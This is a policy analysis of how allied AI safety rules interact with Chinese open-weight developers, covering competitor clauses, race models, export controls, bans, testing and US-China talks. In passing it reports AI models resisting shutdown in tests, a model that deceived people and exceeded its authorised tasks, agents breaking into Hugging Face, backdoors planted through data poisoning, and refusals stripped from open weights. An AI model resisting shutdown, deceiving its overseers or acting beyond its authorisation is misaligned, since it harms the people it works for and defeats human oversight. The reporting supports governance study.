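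Better evidence about established companies comes from a report published on 20 November 2026 by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, they found both start-ups and large companies adopting Chinese open-weight models, and named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years.

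Their stated reasons are that the models are cheap, easy to customise and good enough for the work. None of these reasons is about avoiding safety restrictions, although a model that is easy to customise also has refusals that are easy to remove.

Safeguards add to the price of a closed model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. That is small compared with the price difference between Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. UK AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated network attack cost $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek. If the $85 included a 20% overhead, removing it would lower the price to about $71 (85 / 1.2), still about 60 times DeepSeek's. This calculation applies OpenAI's overhead to Anthropic's price, but no likely correction would close the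 gap.

Refusals matter more in a few kinds of work. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 in July because American models' filters blocked its investigation of an attack. Security researchers and some biologists have similar reasons to switch. For most businesses, price and control over the model probably explain nearly all of the switching, and those reasons would remain if the allied standards disappeared.

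### Is this like carbon leakage?

Economists measure carbon leakage as the share of a group's emission cuts that is offset by resulting increases elsewhere. If regulated factories emit 100 tonnes less and unregulated ones abroad emit 20 tonnes more as a result, leakage is 20%. AI rules could cause similar leakage by making models with safeguards more expensive or less useful.

The comparison with carbon leakage fails first because every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm, while the customers who move to another developer are not equally dangerous. A travel company that uses Qwen to answer its guests does not make a pandemic more likely. For misuse, the leakage that matters is the share of would-be attackers who succeed with another model, which a ranking of total use can't measure.

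Emissions also grow with output, but a published model is just as useful to an attacker however many honest users it has. The risk of accidents does grow with use. For example, the more companies run DeepSeek V4 Pro as an agent, the more often it could resist being shut down, as it did in Concordia AI's tests. Ordinary customers who switch can therefore add to the risk of accidents without adding to the risk of misuse.

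A company that switches from an American model to open Chinese weights and runs them itself pays the Chinese developer nothing. The American developer loses income that the Chinese one doesn't gain, whereas when a factory moves abroad, its new owner earns the profit. According to another Yicai headline, from 23 November, it was still unproven that Chinese models could make money. The American developer's loss may still matter, because American developers fund their safety work from income and investment.

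Some of the leakage can happen within the United States. The White House framework exempts open-weight models, so customers can avoid the models it covers by choosing an American open-weight one, just as they could avoid a carbon tax by buying from exempt domestic factories.

### What the companies' policies say about rivals

OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. If another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements", OpenAI wrote. It set itself four conditions:

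- It must rigorously confirm that the risks have actually changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

The clause drew criticism at the time (Fortune, 2025). It may change, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still referred readers to the April 2025 version.

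The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls the safety of frontier AI a global public good. It says that some protections are worth much less to society if only one company applies them, and that whether Google DeepMind adopts them may depend on whether others across the field do. Unlike OpenAI's clause, this condition can apply before a rival releases something dangerous. The framework presents the measures partly as recommendations to the industry.

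Anthropic changed its rules the most. In its first policy, in 2023, it committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. It dropped that commitment in the February 2026 version. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, identifies the company's weakest-link argument against pausing alone as the main justification for the change. Semafor, a news site, quotes an Anthropic executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

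Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, retains some promises in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". When the February version came out, TIME described two such commitments. Anthropic would match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and it would delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. If several companies each made the second commitment but believed that another company was slightly ahead, none of them would have to delay.

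Mengesha (2026) notes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that Anthropic's earlier policies let the company lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without them. Mengesha approves of conditional rules that companies publish in advance, but points out that this one relaxes a commitment without reducing the harm.

The American clauses let a company lower its safeguards when a rival is careless. DeepSeek's rule for its lowest tier, L1, makes no such exception but has a similar effect. L1 covers models weaker than the strongest open-weight model and requires only the usual safety assessment, so another company's release of a stronger open-weight model can move a DeepSeek model into L1.

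### How the thresholds could ratchet

Thresholds that refer to other companies' models can loosen step by step even if nearly every company follows its own policy. For example, on an imaginary scale of hacking ability, the strongest open-weight model might score 60 and the best closed model 80.

1. DeepSeek has an unreleased model that scores 70. It belongs in the middle tier, L2, so publishing its weights requires extra safeguards and approval.
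2. A careless company publishes the weights of a model that scores 72, with no testing.
3. DeepSeek's model is now weaker than the strongest open-weight model. It drops to L1 and needs only the usual assessment, although nothing about it has changed.
4. OpenAI may conclude that a rival has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and lower its own requirements.
5. An American company releases a closed model that scores 90. The top tier, L3, now starts at 90. A later DeepSeek model that scores 85 would have needed a documented safety margin before, but is now in L2 and doesn't.
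6. If DeepSeek publishes that model, the open baseline rises to 85. Any developer with a rule like DeepSeek's can then publish anything weaker after ordinary checks.

Only the company in step 2 was careless.

The baseline can't fall, because nobody can recall published weights. If Bₜ is the strongest open-weight model's score after release number t, and cₜ is the score of the model in that release, then:

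Bₜ = max(Bₜ₋₁, cₜ)

One release is enough to raise B, and B stays raised even if the developer later goes bankrupt or adopts the strictest policy.

Safeguards on closed models can be restored, so if OpenAI lowered its requirements, it could raise them again the next day. But its promise to stay more protective than the rival requires very little. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 95% of dangerous requests and the rival's blocked 20%, OpenAI could drop to 21% and still keep that promise. Preventing that drop is left to OpenAI's own judgement of whether the overall risk would meaningfully rise.

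A series of small increases in danger can pass such a test. If each release added 5% to the danger from existing models, every developer could reasonably call its own addition small, but the danger would nearly double after 14 releases (1.05¹⁴ ≈ 1.98). Measuring each release against the danger at a fixed date would reveal the growth.

DeepSeek could stop the ratchet if it takes seriously the cumulative risk that its policy requires it to record. It could then refuse a release that looks harmless compared with the latest rival model. Its red lines are also meant to describe unacceptable risk in the world, so they shouldn't move whenever another company releases a model.

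OpenAI's conduct has also gone against step 4. Around the time Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a capable hacking model with weak safeguards, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking and would need stronger safeguards. The ratchet is a weakness in how the policies are written, but no American company has clearly used one of these clauses yet.

The clauses can do damage before anyone uses them, though, because they leave each company guessing how the others will respond. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players had to contribute enough together to avoid a catastrophe. When the players, like AI companies, didn't know where the threshold for catastrophe lay, contributions collapsed, even among those who understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate.

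### The case for judging marginal risk

A rule based on marginal risk lets companies drop precautions that no longer achieve anything. If the displacement argument is right, one of these is refusing help that attackers can easily get from an open model, because such refusals mostly inconvenience honest users.

A developer that ignores what others have released may also lose customers and income for no benefit, while a less careful company gains influence over how the industry develops. This is Anthropic's argument against pausing alone, applied to safeguards.

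Open release has benefits that a rule based only on absolute danger would overlook. According to 程, DeepSeek's policy lists faster research, outside scrutiny of model behavior, local control of data, and defensive tools that users can adapt. DeepSeek also argues that open models make everyone less dependent on a single point of failure. These benefits could outweigh a small added danger but are unlikely to outweigh a large one.

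The case for relaxing rules because a rival is careless is much stronger for misuse than for loss of control. An attacker who already has a good enough model gains little from a second one. But a rival's unsafe agents don't make a company's own agents any safer. Suppose a rival's agents have a 1% chance of escaping control in a year, and the company lets the risk from its own agents rise from 1% to 2%. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one escape rises by almost a full percentage point. A rival's carelessness can therefore justify relaxing a refusal that no longer protects anyone, but not the tests and monitoring that keep a company's own systems under control.

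Even for misuse, the developer should have to show that attackers could use the rival's model instead, since a model with the same overall score may be much less useful for a particular attack. OpenAI's requirement to confirm that the risks have changed is therefore sensible, and a public account of the evidence would make the confirmation more convincing.

### A model of the race

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) uses a mathematical model to study how an unsafe follower affects a race. Two players, either companies or countries, compete to build a powerful technology. Each starts with a capability drawn at random from the same range and chooses how much to invest in safety. A player that invests more lowers the chance of a disaster that would harm both players, but also lowers its own chance of winning.

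The model builds on the one by Armstrong and colleagues from 2016, in which a player's performance is its capability minus its investment in safety. There, the better performer always wins, however small its lead, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues relax both assumptions. Luck plays a part in who wins, and a number m sets how decisive a lead is. A standard function of this kind, with y₁ and y₂ for the players' performance, gives the first player's chance of winning as:

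p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(y₁ − y₂)))

With a lead of 0.1, the chance is 52% when m is 1, 73% when m is 10 and more than 99% when m is 50.

The loser's safety counts too, because the loser may also have built a dangerous system. Overall safety is a weighted average:

S = γ × (winner's safety) + (1 − γ) × (loser's safety)

When γ is 1, only the winner affects the risk of disaster, as in the older model. As γ falls, the loser matters more. Emery and colleagues find that, for plausible values of γ, this steadily raises the risk, whether or not the players know each other's capabilities.

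The paper gives two reasons. One is a selection effect, because the loser is more likely to be the weaker player, and weaker players cut more corners to keep up. The other is moral hazard. If overall safety depends on both players, each can rely partly on the other's efforts and invest less itself. The paper compares this to cutting global carbon emissions rather than building a dyke.

An example with invented numbers shows what a rule for the leader alone might do. Safety, S, runs from 0 to 1, and the chance of disaster is 1 − S. An allied developer has a capability of 1.5 and invests 0.8 in safety, while an outsider has a capability of 1.3 and invests 0.7. This leaves them with performance of 0.7 and 0.6, so with m at 10 the ally has a 73% chance of winning. A new law then makes the ally invest 1.0, which cuts its performance to 0.5 and its chance of winning to 27%.

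| Whose safety counts | Chance of disaster without the law | With the law |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only the winner's | 22.7% | 21.9% |
| Both equally | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Only the loser's | 27.3% | 8.1% |

Without the law, the risk rises down the column, as the selection effect predicts, but with the law it falls because the loser is now usually the careful ally. If only the winner matters, the law barely reduces the risk, since its main effect is to make the outsider more likely to win. In a race where luck matters more, with m at 1, the same law would cut the winner-only risk from 24.8% to 15.7%.

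These figures assume that the outsider doesn't react. If it relied on the ally's extra care and cut its own safety from 0.7 to 0.5, the risk in the middle row would return to 25%. An allied rule can therefore fail because the ally loses the race or because the outsider becomes less careful. The likelihood of either depends on how decisive the lead is and how the outsider responds, which nobody has measured for real developers.

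The model leaves out much that could change the result. Capability is fixed at the start, so a follower can't learn from the leader's published research or train on the outputs of the leader's models. Safety always reduces performance in the model, even though customers sometimes prefer a safer product. The players also choose only once, so they can't react to an accident.

Published estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models could make the race more dangerous. Players who learn that they are close may cut corners to win, while those who learn that they are far apart compete less. Emery and colleagues find that openness about capabilities increases the danger when a small lead decides the race, but often reduces it when luck plays a larger part. Greater hostility between the players makes the race riskier in both cases, particularly when leads are decisive and the loser's safety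 strongly affects the overall risk.

### Delays that no law required

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Yicai's article on DeepSeek's policy says OpenAI had also paused training of internal models to meet its safety standards.

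The shelving is good evidence that a leading developer will give up a release date for safety, but weaker evidence that it would give up a profitable product. Customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. The wait was short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

Anthropic's delay affects an earlier stage of development: pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In an essay of 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety progress by January is unsatisfactory. The purpose is to protect the model's weights better and improve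 its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. These reports rely on Amodei's essay, although Anthropic now has outside evaluators working inside the company who could contradict a false account.

Besides time, the company gave up some work on more capable models and some use of its new ones. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in recent months. It limited internal use of one frontier model until it had done more tests. It also paused general release of new frontier models to improve its filters against misuse. Rojas says that pause lasted until the filters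 improved, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that it is still in effect.

Other details make the delay look smaller. Anthropic's smaller research projects continue, and Amodei expects them to make up some, "but far from all", of the lost time. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it to research more capable ones, but Amodei recommends that a law require more than 60 days. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, even after losing six weeks, Anthropic would make as much progress in a year as it previously made in about 92 weeks (46 × 2).

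The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after it went public. One day's price has many causes, but the rise counts against the idea that investors will punish a listed company for any delay.

Amodei calls commercial pressure towards lower standards "very real", but thinks a company can counteract it by setting an example that staff, customers and the press reward. The example has more influence if the company is ahead of its competitors, but staying ahead speeds up the race. DeepSeek published its policy three days after Amodei's essay. That was hardly enough time to write a 12-page summary and set up a committee in response, but the same public alarm may have influenced both companies.

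Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only about 12 to 23% of a six- to twelve-month lead over a Chinese one. Most of the pressure on Anthropic to hurry should therefore come from other American companies, which allied governments can regulate. A rule that made all American companies wait six weeks would keep them in the same order and use up only a small part of their lead over China. Repeated every few months, though, such waits would soon use up the rest.

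## What could put outside developers under common limits?

Allied governments can try to limit the capability of Chinese developers' models, improve the safeguards on them, restrict the market for them, or persuade the developers and the Chinese government to accept common rules. Most of these measures work best before a developer publishes a model's weights. Afterwards, they can affect the next model and sometimes the companies that host or use the current one, but they can't recover weights that people have already downloaded.

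### Chips and distillation

Export controls make it harder for Chinese developers to get the chips that train and run large models. In November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That month's restrictions on renting chips in foreign data centres are meant to close a loophole in these controls.

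A developer with fewer chips can often reach the same capability later, because better training methods keep reducing the computing it takes. Suppose a leader and a follower use the same methods, and the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. A follower with 1/k of the leader's computing power then trails by:

extra lag in years = log k / log g

If g is 4, a follower with half the leader's computing power is six months behind, and one with a quarter is a year behind. If methods improved faster and g were 16, each halving of computing power would add only three months to the lag. A leader that kept its best methods secret would gain more time than the formula gives.

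In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Chip controls therefore achieve less than they would if progress came mainly from bigger training runs. But Kaplan also thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research, so a chip shortage could also slow the search for better algorithms.

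The main objection to the controls is that they push China to make its own chips. Asia Times describes this view as the consensus among Chinese commentators, and Bessent partly agrees. Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while they build up domestic supply, though he thinks they are probably many years behind. If so, the controls work for now but will become less effective as Chinese chips improve.

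Measures against distillation also aim to lengthen the lag. American companies can refuse suspicious accounts, and the government can punish developers that distill their models anyway, but this requires proof, which is hard to get. In July, officials accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denied it, and Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls the charge technically weak, citing Nathan Lambert's view that the timing made any effect from Fable 5 unlikely. The article proposes that companies take such complaints to the International Trade Commission, which can bar infringing products from the American market, but by then the model already exists and people may have its weights.

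Chip controls and measures against distillation can only give defenders more time to prepare; they do not weaken a model that is already public. If open-source maintainers kept working at the pace they repaired the flaws Anthropic reported in 2026, six extra months would allow about 540 more repairs, roughly a tenth of the flaws reported by November.

### Bans

The Republican chairs of two House committees recommended in November that the government bar Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and build up American open models. Narrower state-level bans already exist in Virginia, Texas and New York, according to *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026). One bill in Congress would ban Chinese AI from federal employees' government devices, and another would extend the ban to all federal agencies' operations.

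The best argument for these bans is the risk of sabotage. Fedasiuk cites research in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, so ordinary tests can easily miss it. Fedasiuk gives no example of a leading Chinese developer planting one, but a power company may reasonably prefer not to take the risk. Such a ban still works after people have downloaded the weights, because it governs what the power company runs.

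Procurement rules do almost nothing about misuse, since criminals don't follow them. A general ban on Chinese models would not stop criminals either. Fedasiuk calls such a ban unenforceable, because dozens of mirror sites offer the models and customers can route their requests through intermediaries. It would also cover thousands of models that people with no connection to China's security services have built on Chinese ones.

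After Kimi K3 came out, American officials considered broader restrictions, including the use of emergency economic powers. Just Security reports that 179 AI companies wrote to oppose restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and that OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them. Many American companies use these models, so the letter partly reflects their commercial interests.

A ban based on nationality also gives a developer no reason to improve its safeguards. If DeepSeek built the best safeguards in the industry, a federal contractor still couldn't use its models.

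### Testing as a condition of market access

Just Security instead proposes testing all highly capable models, American or Chinese, open or closed, for dangers in hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. A model that passed could enter the American market, but the regulator could withdraw it if later tests found a flaw. China already requires foreign and domestic developers to pass its own assessment before they offer a model to the public there, so Beijing could hardly object to foreign tests in principle.

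Just Security describes several ideas for who would do the testing. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. A bill called the Great American AI Act would have CAISI run a network of vetted auditors.

Under equal terms, Chinese developers would gain something from better safeguards, but how much is uncertain. Downloads earn a developer nothing, so the American market matters mainly for paid services and the influence that comes with wide use.

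Deciding what to test is harder. Fedasiuk reports that, under common jailbreaks, DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, compared with 8% for comparable American models. A rule that models may comply with at most 20% of such requests would have excluded R1. But DeepSeek could train a later model to pass the test and then publish its weights, and someone could remove its refusals in minutes.

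To guard against catastrophic misuse, the regulator would have to test open-weight models with their refusals removed. A closed model with dangerous abilities could still pass because of its safeguards, while an open model with the same abilities would fail. The rules would be the same for Chinese and American developers, such as Moonshot and Meta, but much stricter for open models than for closed ones. Just Security leaves the technical criteria to later work, so it doesn't settle whether that difference would be acceptable.

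Developers might respond by removing dangerous skills before release, as Moonshot tried with Kimi K3.1 Pro. That would protect people outside the United States too. But a developer that cared little about American customers could skip the test and publish the weights on a Chinese website, where anyone could download them. Conditions on market access therefore reduce misuse only if developers want that access enough to hold back dangerous weights everywhere. An attacker could also keep using a model after its approval was withdrawn, even though law-abiding companies would stop.

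### Public warnings

Remler's proposed 72-hour risk assessments would warn customers, cloud companies and defenders about a new Chinese model, and might embarrass its developer into improving the next one. By June 2026 the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models. That month, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. CAISI still published assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 soon afterwards.

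A quick warning about Kimi K3 was possible before anyone could download the model, because Moonshot released it as a service on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. The American and British institutes tested it about a week after the service launched. If a developer publishes weights on the first day, even a 72-hour assessment would come after the model had spread.

Three days is enough to run automated hacking tests, but probably not to find out whether a model can help a biologist make a weapon. A detailed public report could also show attackers which model to use. Remler therefore wants the Department of Energy to run classified tests of Chinese models as well. The department has relevant experience because its nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models in secret for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024.

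### Duties for hosts and cloud companies

A company that runs a Chinese model for its customers can add filters that the developer left out. Fedasiuk suggests that the Commerce Department use the powers it applied to Chinese connected cars to set minimum safety scores for models that American cloud companies offer. If the score applied to the whole service, a cloud company could bring a badly guarded model up to the minimum by adding good filters. Remler's softer proposal is for the department to establish best practices for cloud companies that deploy and monitor models from untrusted developers.

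This remedy continues to work after a developer has published the weights, at least for copies that run on American clouds. The size of the largest models helps. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes about:

2,800 / 141 ≈ 20 chips

Storing each parameter in half a byte would reduce this to 10 chips. Few criminals own such a machine, so many would have to rent one.

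A customer can rent access to a hosted Kimi K3 service, where the host sees every request, or rent bare machines and load a private copy. With a private copy, the cloud company may not know what the machines are running. To apply limits to private copies, cloud companies would have to identify customers who rent many chips and perhaps monitor their activity more closely, which honest customers would dislike. Attackers could also get around the limits by using a foreign cloud or a smaller model.

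Fedasiuk would require websites that distribute model weights to take steps such as recording where each model came from and scanning for tampering. By April 2025 the security firm Protect AI had flagged about 352,000 suspicious files in 51,700 models on Hugging Face. Scanning mainly protects people from sabotaged models and does little to prevent misuse of models that work as intended. Fedasiuk also concedes that heavy requirements could drive developers to Chinese hosts that do no screening.

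### What Trump and Xi agreed

China and the United States held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Six months later in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the American administration changed. Asia Society, an American organisation that studies relations with Asia, attributes this mainly to the talks being run by diplomats and White House staff rather than by institutions with expertise in frontier models and authority over them.

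Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 produced a plan for a new AI dialogue. Beijing announced it as a formal outcome, but Washington at first issued no matching statement. An article from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai welcomed the meeting for bringing AI into a more pragmatic dialogue. Specialists writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the new channels would achieve.

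During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments set up the planned dialogue, scheduled another exchange for November and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents, according to the official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American statement calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Neither quoted passage limits what a developer may train or release. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

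The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two countries would use the dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents. The public outcome was vaguer, with Trump saying that both leaders wanted at least minimum guardrails but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump also spoke against strong regulation of AI that day.

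Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this will work. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

These meetings have not put Chinese developers under common safety limits. The incident channel could still help with accidents, though it would not stop criminals from misusing downloaded models. If a Chinese company's agents broke into American computers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a prompt warning could help the victims respond and keep the US government from mistaking the accident for an attack.

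Besides mistrust, Asia Society sees a practical obstacle that it calls the "expertise-authority gap". In the United States, CAISI knows how to test frontier models but can't stop a release, while the security agencies have more power but less experience testing them. In China, several ministries and security bodies have a stake in AI, but none has clear responsibility for evaluating frontier risks. Even if Trump and Xi agreed on a limit, neither government has an institution ready to determine whether a model exceeds it and act on the result.

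### What would the two sides have to verify?

The checks depend on what developers promise:

| Promise | What the other side would need to check |
|---|---|
| Not to train above an agreed amount of computing | Where the large stocks of chips are, and how developers use them |
| Not to build a model above an agreed capability | Whether the developer submitted its strongest model, and whether the tests drew out the model's full ability |
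| Not to publish dangerous weights | Whether evaluators tested the same weights that the developer published |
| To report serious accidents | Whether the company's records match its reports |

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) bases verification on chips because they are easier to count than algorithms. Each advanced chip would have a unique identity in a registry, and auditors would track it from owner to owner and make random inspections. They could also send coded challenges to random chips in a data centre. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditors would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing.

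Random checks can work without inspecting everything. If a fraction f of the registered chips is doing forbidden work and auditors check n chips at random, their chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of registered chips are being used to cheat, 300 checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one, but that chance falls to 26% if only 0.1% are. The method can't detect cheating on chips outside the registry, which could include smuggled chips and those that China makes itself. Better algorithms would also let a developer build a dangerous model with fewer chips, so negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit.

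Rivals can develop such checks together without giving away much. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers the risks that joint safety research could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal national security information, or let one side plant a backdoor in shared software. It concludes that shared protocols and ways of verifying claims about AI may be particularly suitable for cooperation.

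There are Cold War precedents for cooperation between rivals. American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify nuclear tests, and in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive details of the weapons, and that each country benefited when the other was less likely to fire a weapon by accident. A method for keeping AI agents from copying themselves might also benefit both sides and be possible to share without revealing sensitive details.

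Biology is more contentious. Asia Society thinks biological, chemical and nuclear risks may be the easiest subject for early talks, because neither government wants terrorists to have such weapons. Hacking is harder to discuss with a country accused of hacking American infrastructure. Bucknall and colleagues warn that testing AI models for these weapons risks can reveal sensitive information. Governments could address both points by agreeing on which abilities are unacceptable and how to report results, while keeping the test questions secret.

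### The Manchester Compact and limits between companies

On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, his office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

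The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact could cover the four outside developers' home country, which the network of allied institutes doesn't. But the G20 works by consensus and can't punish a member that breaks a promise. The compact's value would depend largely on what the independent checks involve. If every country could choose its own inspectors and keep their findings secret, outsiders would learn little. Strict foreign inspections would reveal more, but neither Trump nor Xi has said he would accept them. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, so a slow negotiation could delay British rules as well.

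Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a different proposal on the same day. As The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want AI companies to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th word or piece of a word, perplexity over N of them is:

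exp(−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pN))

A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. If that probability were one half, its perplexity would be 2, and lower perplexity is better.

Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI on the idea but objected to using perplexity as the measure, because it misses much of what makes a model capable and companies could easily game it. Using it would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks and can make an agent much more capable without making it better at predicting text.

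An agreed limit binds only the companies that join, so a pause by OpenAI and Anthropic alone would gain time only until Moonshot caught up. Outsiders could measure the perplexity of an open-weight Chinese model without its developer's help, but only after its release, when it would be too late to stop it. Applying the limit to Chinese models before release would require their developers' cooperation and some way to inspect unreleased models.

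### Allies first, or everyone from the start?

Belfield argues for starting with allies. Governments that already test models together would agree on strict domestic rules, and an international agency that grows out of their cooperation would check compliance. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would then let only countries with approved rules import the most advanced chips. A country outside the group could join by accepting the same inspections.

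Allied governments have unusual control over AI chips. According to Belfield, each nuclear technology on an international control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. If allies set the rules first, China also can't veto them or weaken them in negotiation. Remler proposes a much smaller step: monthly meetings between the United States and a core group of allies, mainly to share information about Chinese AI and coordinate responses.

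Outside developers would join only if the chips and markets they gained were worth more to them than the burden of complying, which includes letting foreigners inspect their data centres.

Current American policy doesn't make that offer. Its chip controls apply to Chinese companies because they are Chinese, so none of them can earn better chips with better safeguards. The small number of H200 orders may mean that V is already falling, though the H200 is not Nvidia's best chip. China can also build a group of its own. Asia Times reports that in July China announced AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the global South.

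People who want China involved from the start argue that excluding it removes its developers' reason to comply and the channel for warning them. Just Security suggests inviting China to help build a neutral international testing agency whose assessments all governments would accept. Chinese developers would find it harder to dismiss its tests as protectionism, and American officials would have someone to call when they found a dangerous flaw in a Chinese model.

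Some evidence suggests the two sides could agree on what such an agency would do. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, calls for comparable safety tests, checks on whether companies keep their commitments, joint responses to incidents, and coordinated rules for open models. Its contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Cambridge University and SaferAI, but nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai. The report doesn't represent the views of the Chinese government or any of the companies. It also finds that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it examined had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, so many governments would need to improve their own reporting even if they were willing to cooperate.

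Inclusive rules may take longer to write and end up weaker. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows that the immediate obstacle to common rules can be Washington rather than Beijing. Supporters of an allied group could reply that China can easily praise cooperation when nobody asks it to open its data centres. They could add that Chinese developers have borrowed ideas from allied standards they did not help write, as DeepSeek did with "systemic risk".

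The American government tightened chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still agreed to talk about guardrails. Pressure and dialogue can therefore coexist, which also weakens a simple version of the case for inclusion. But the dialogue has not yet produced limits on any company, so it doesn't show that China would accept strict rules under pressure.

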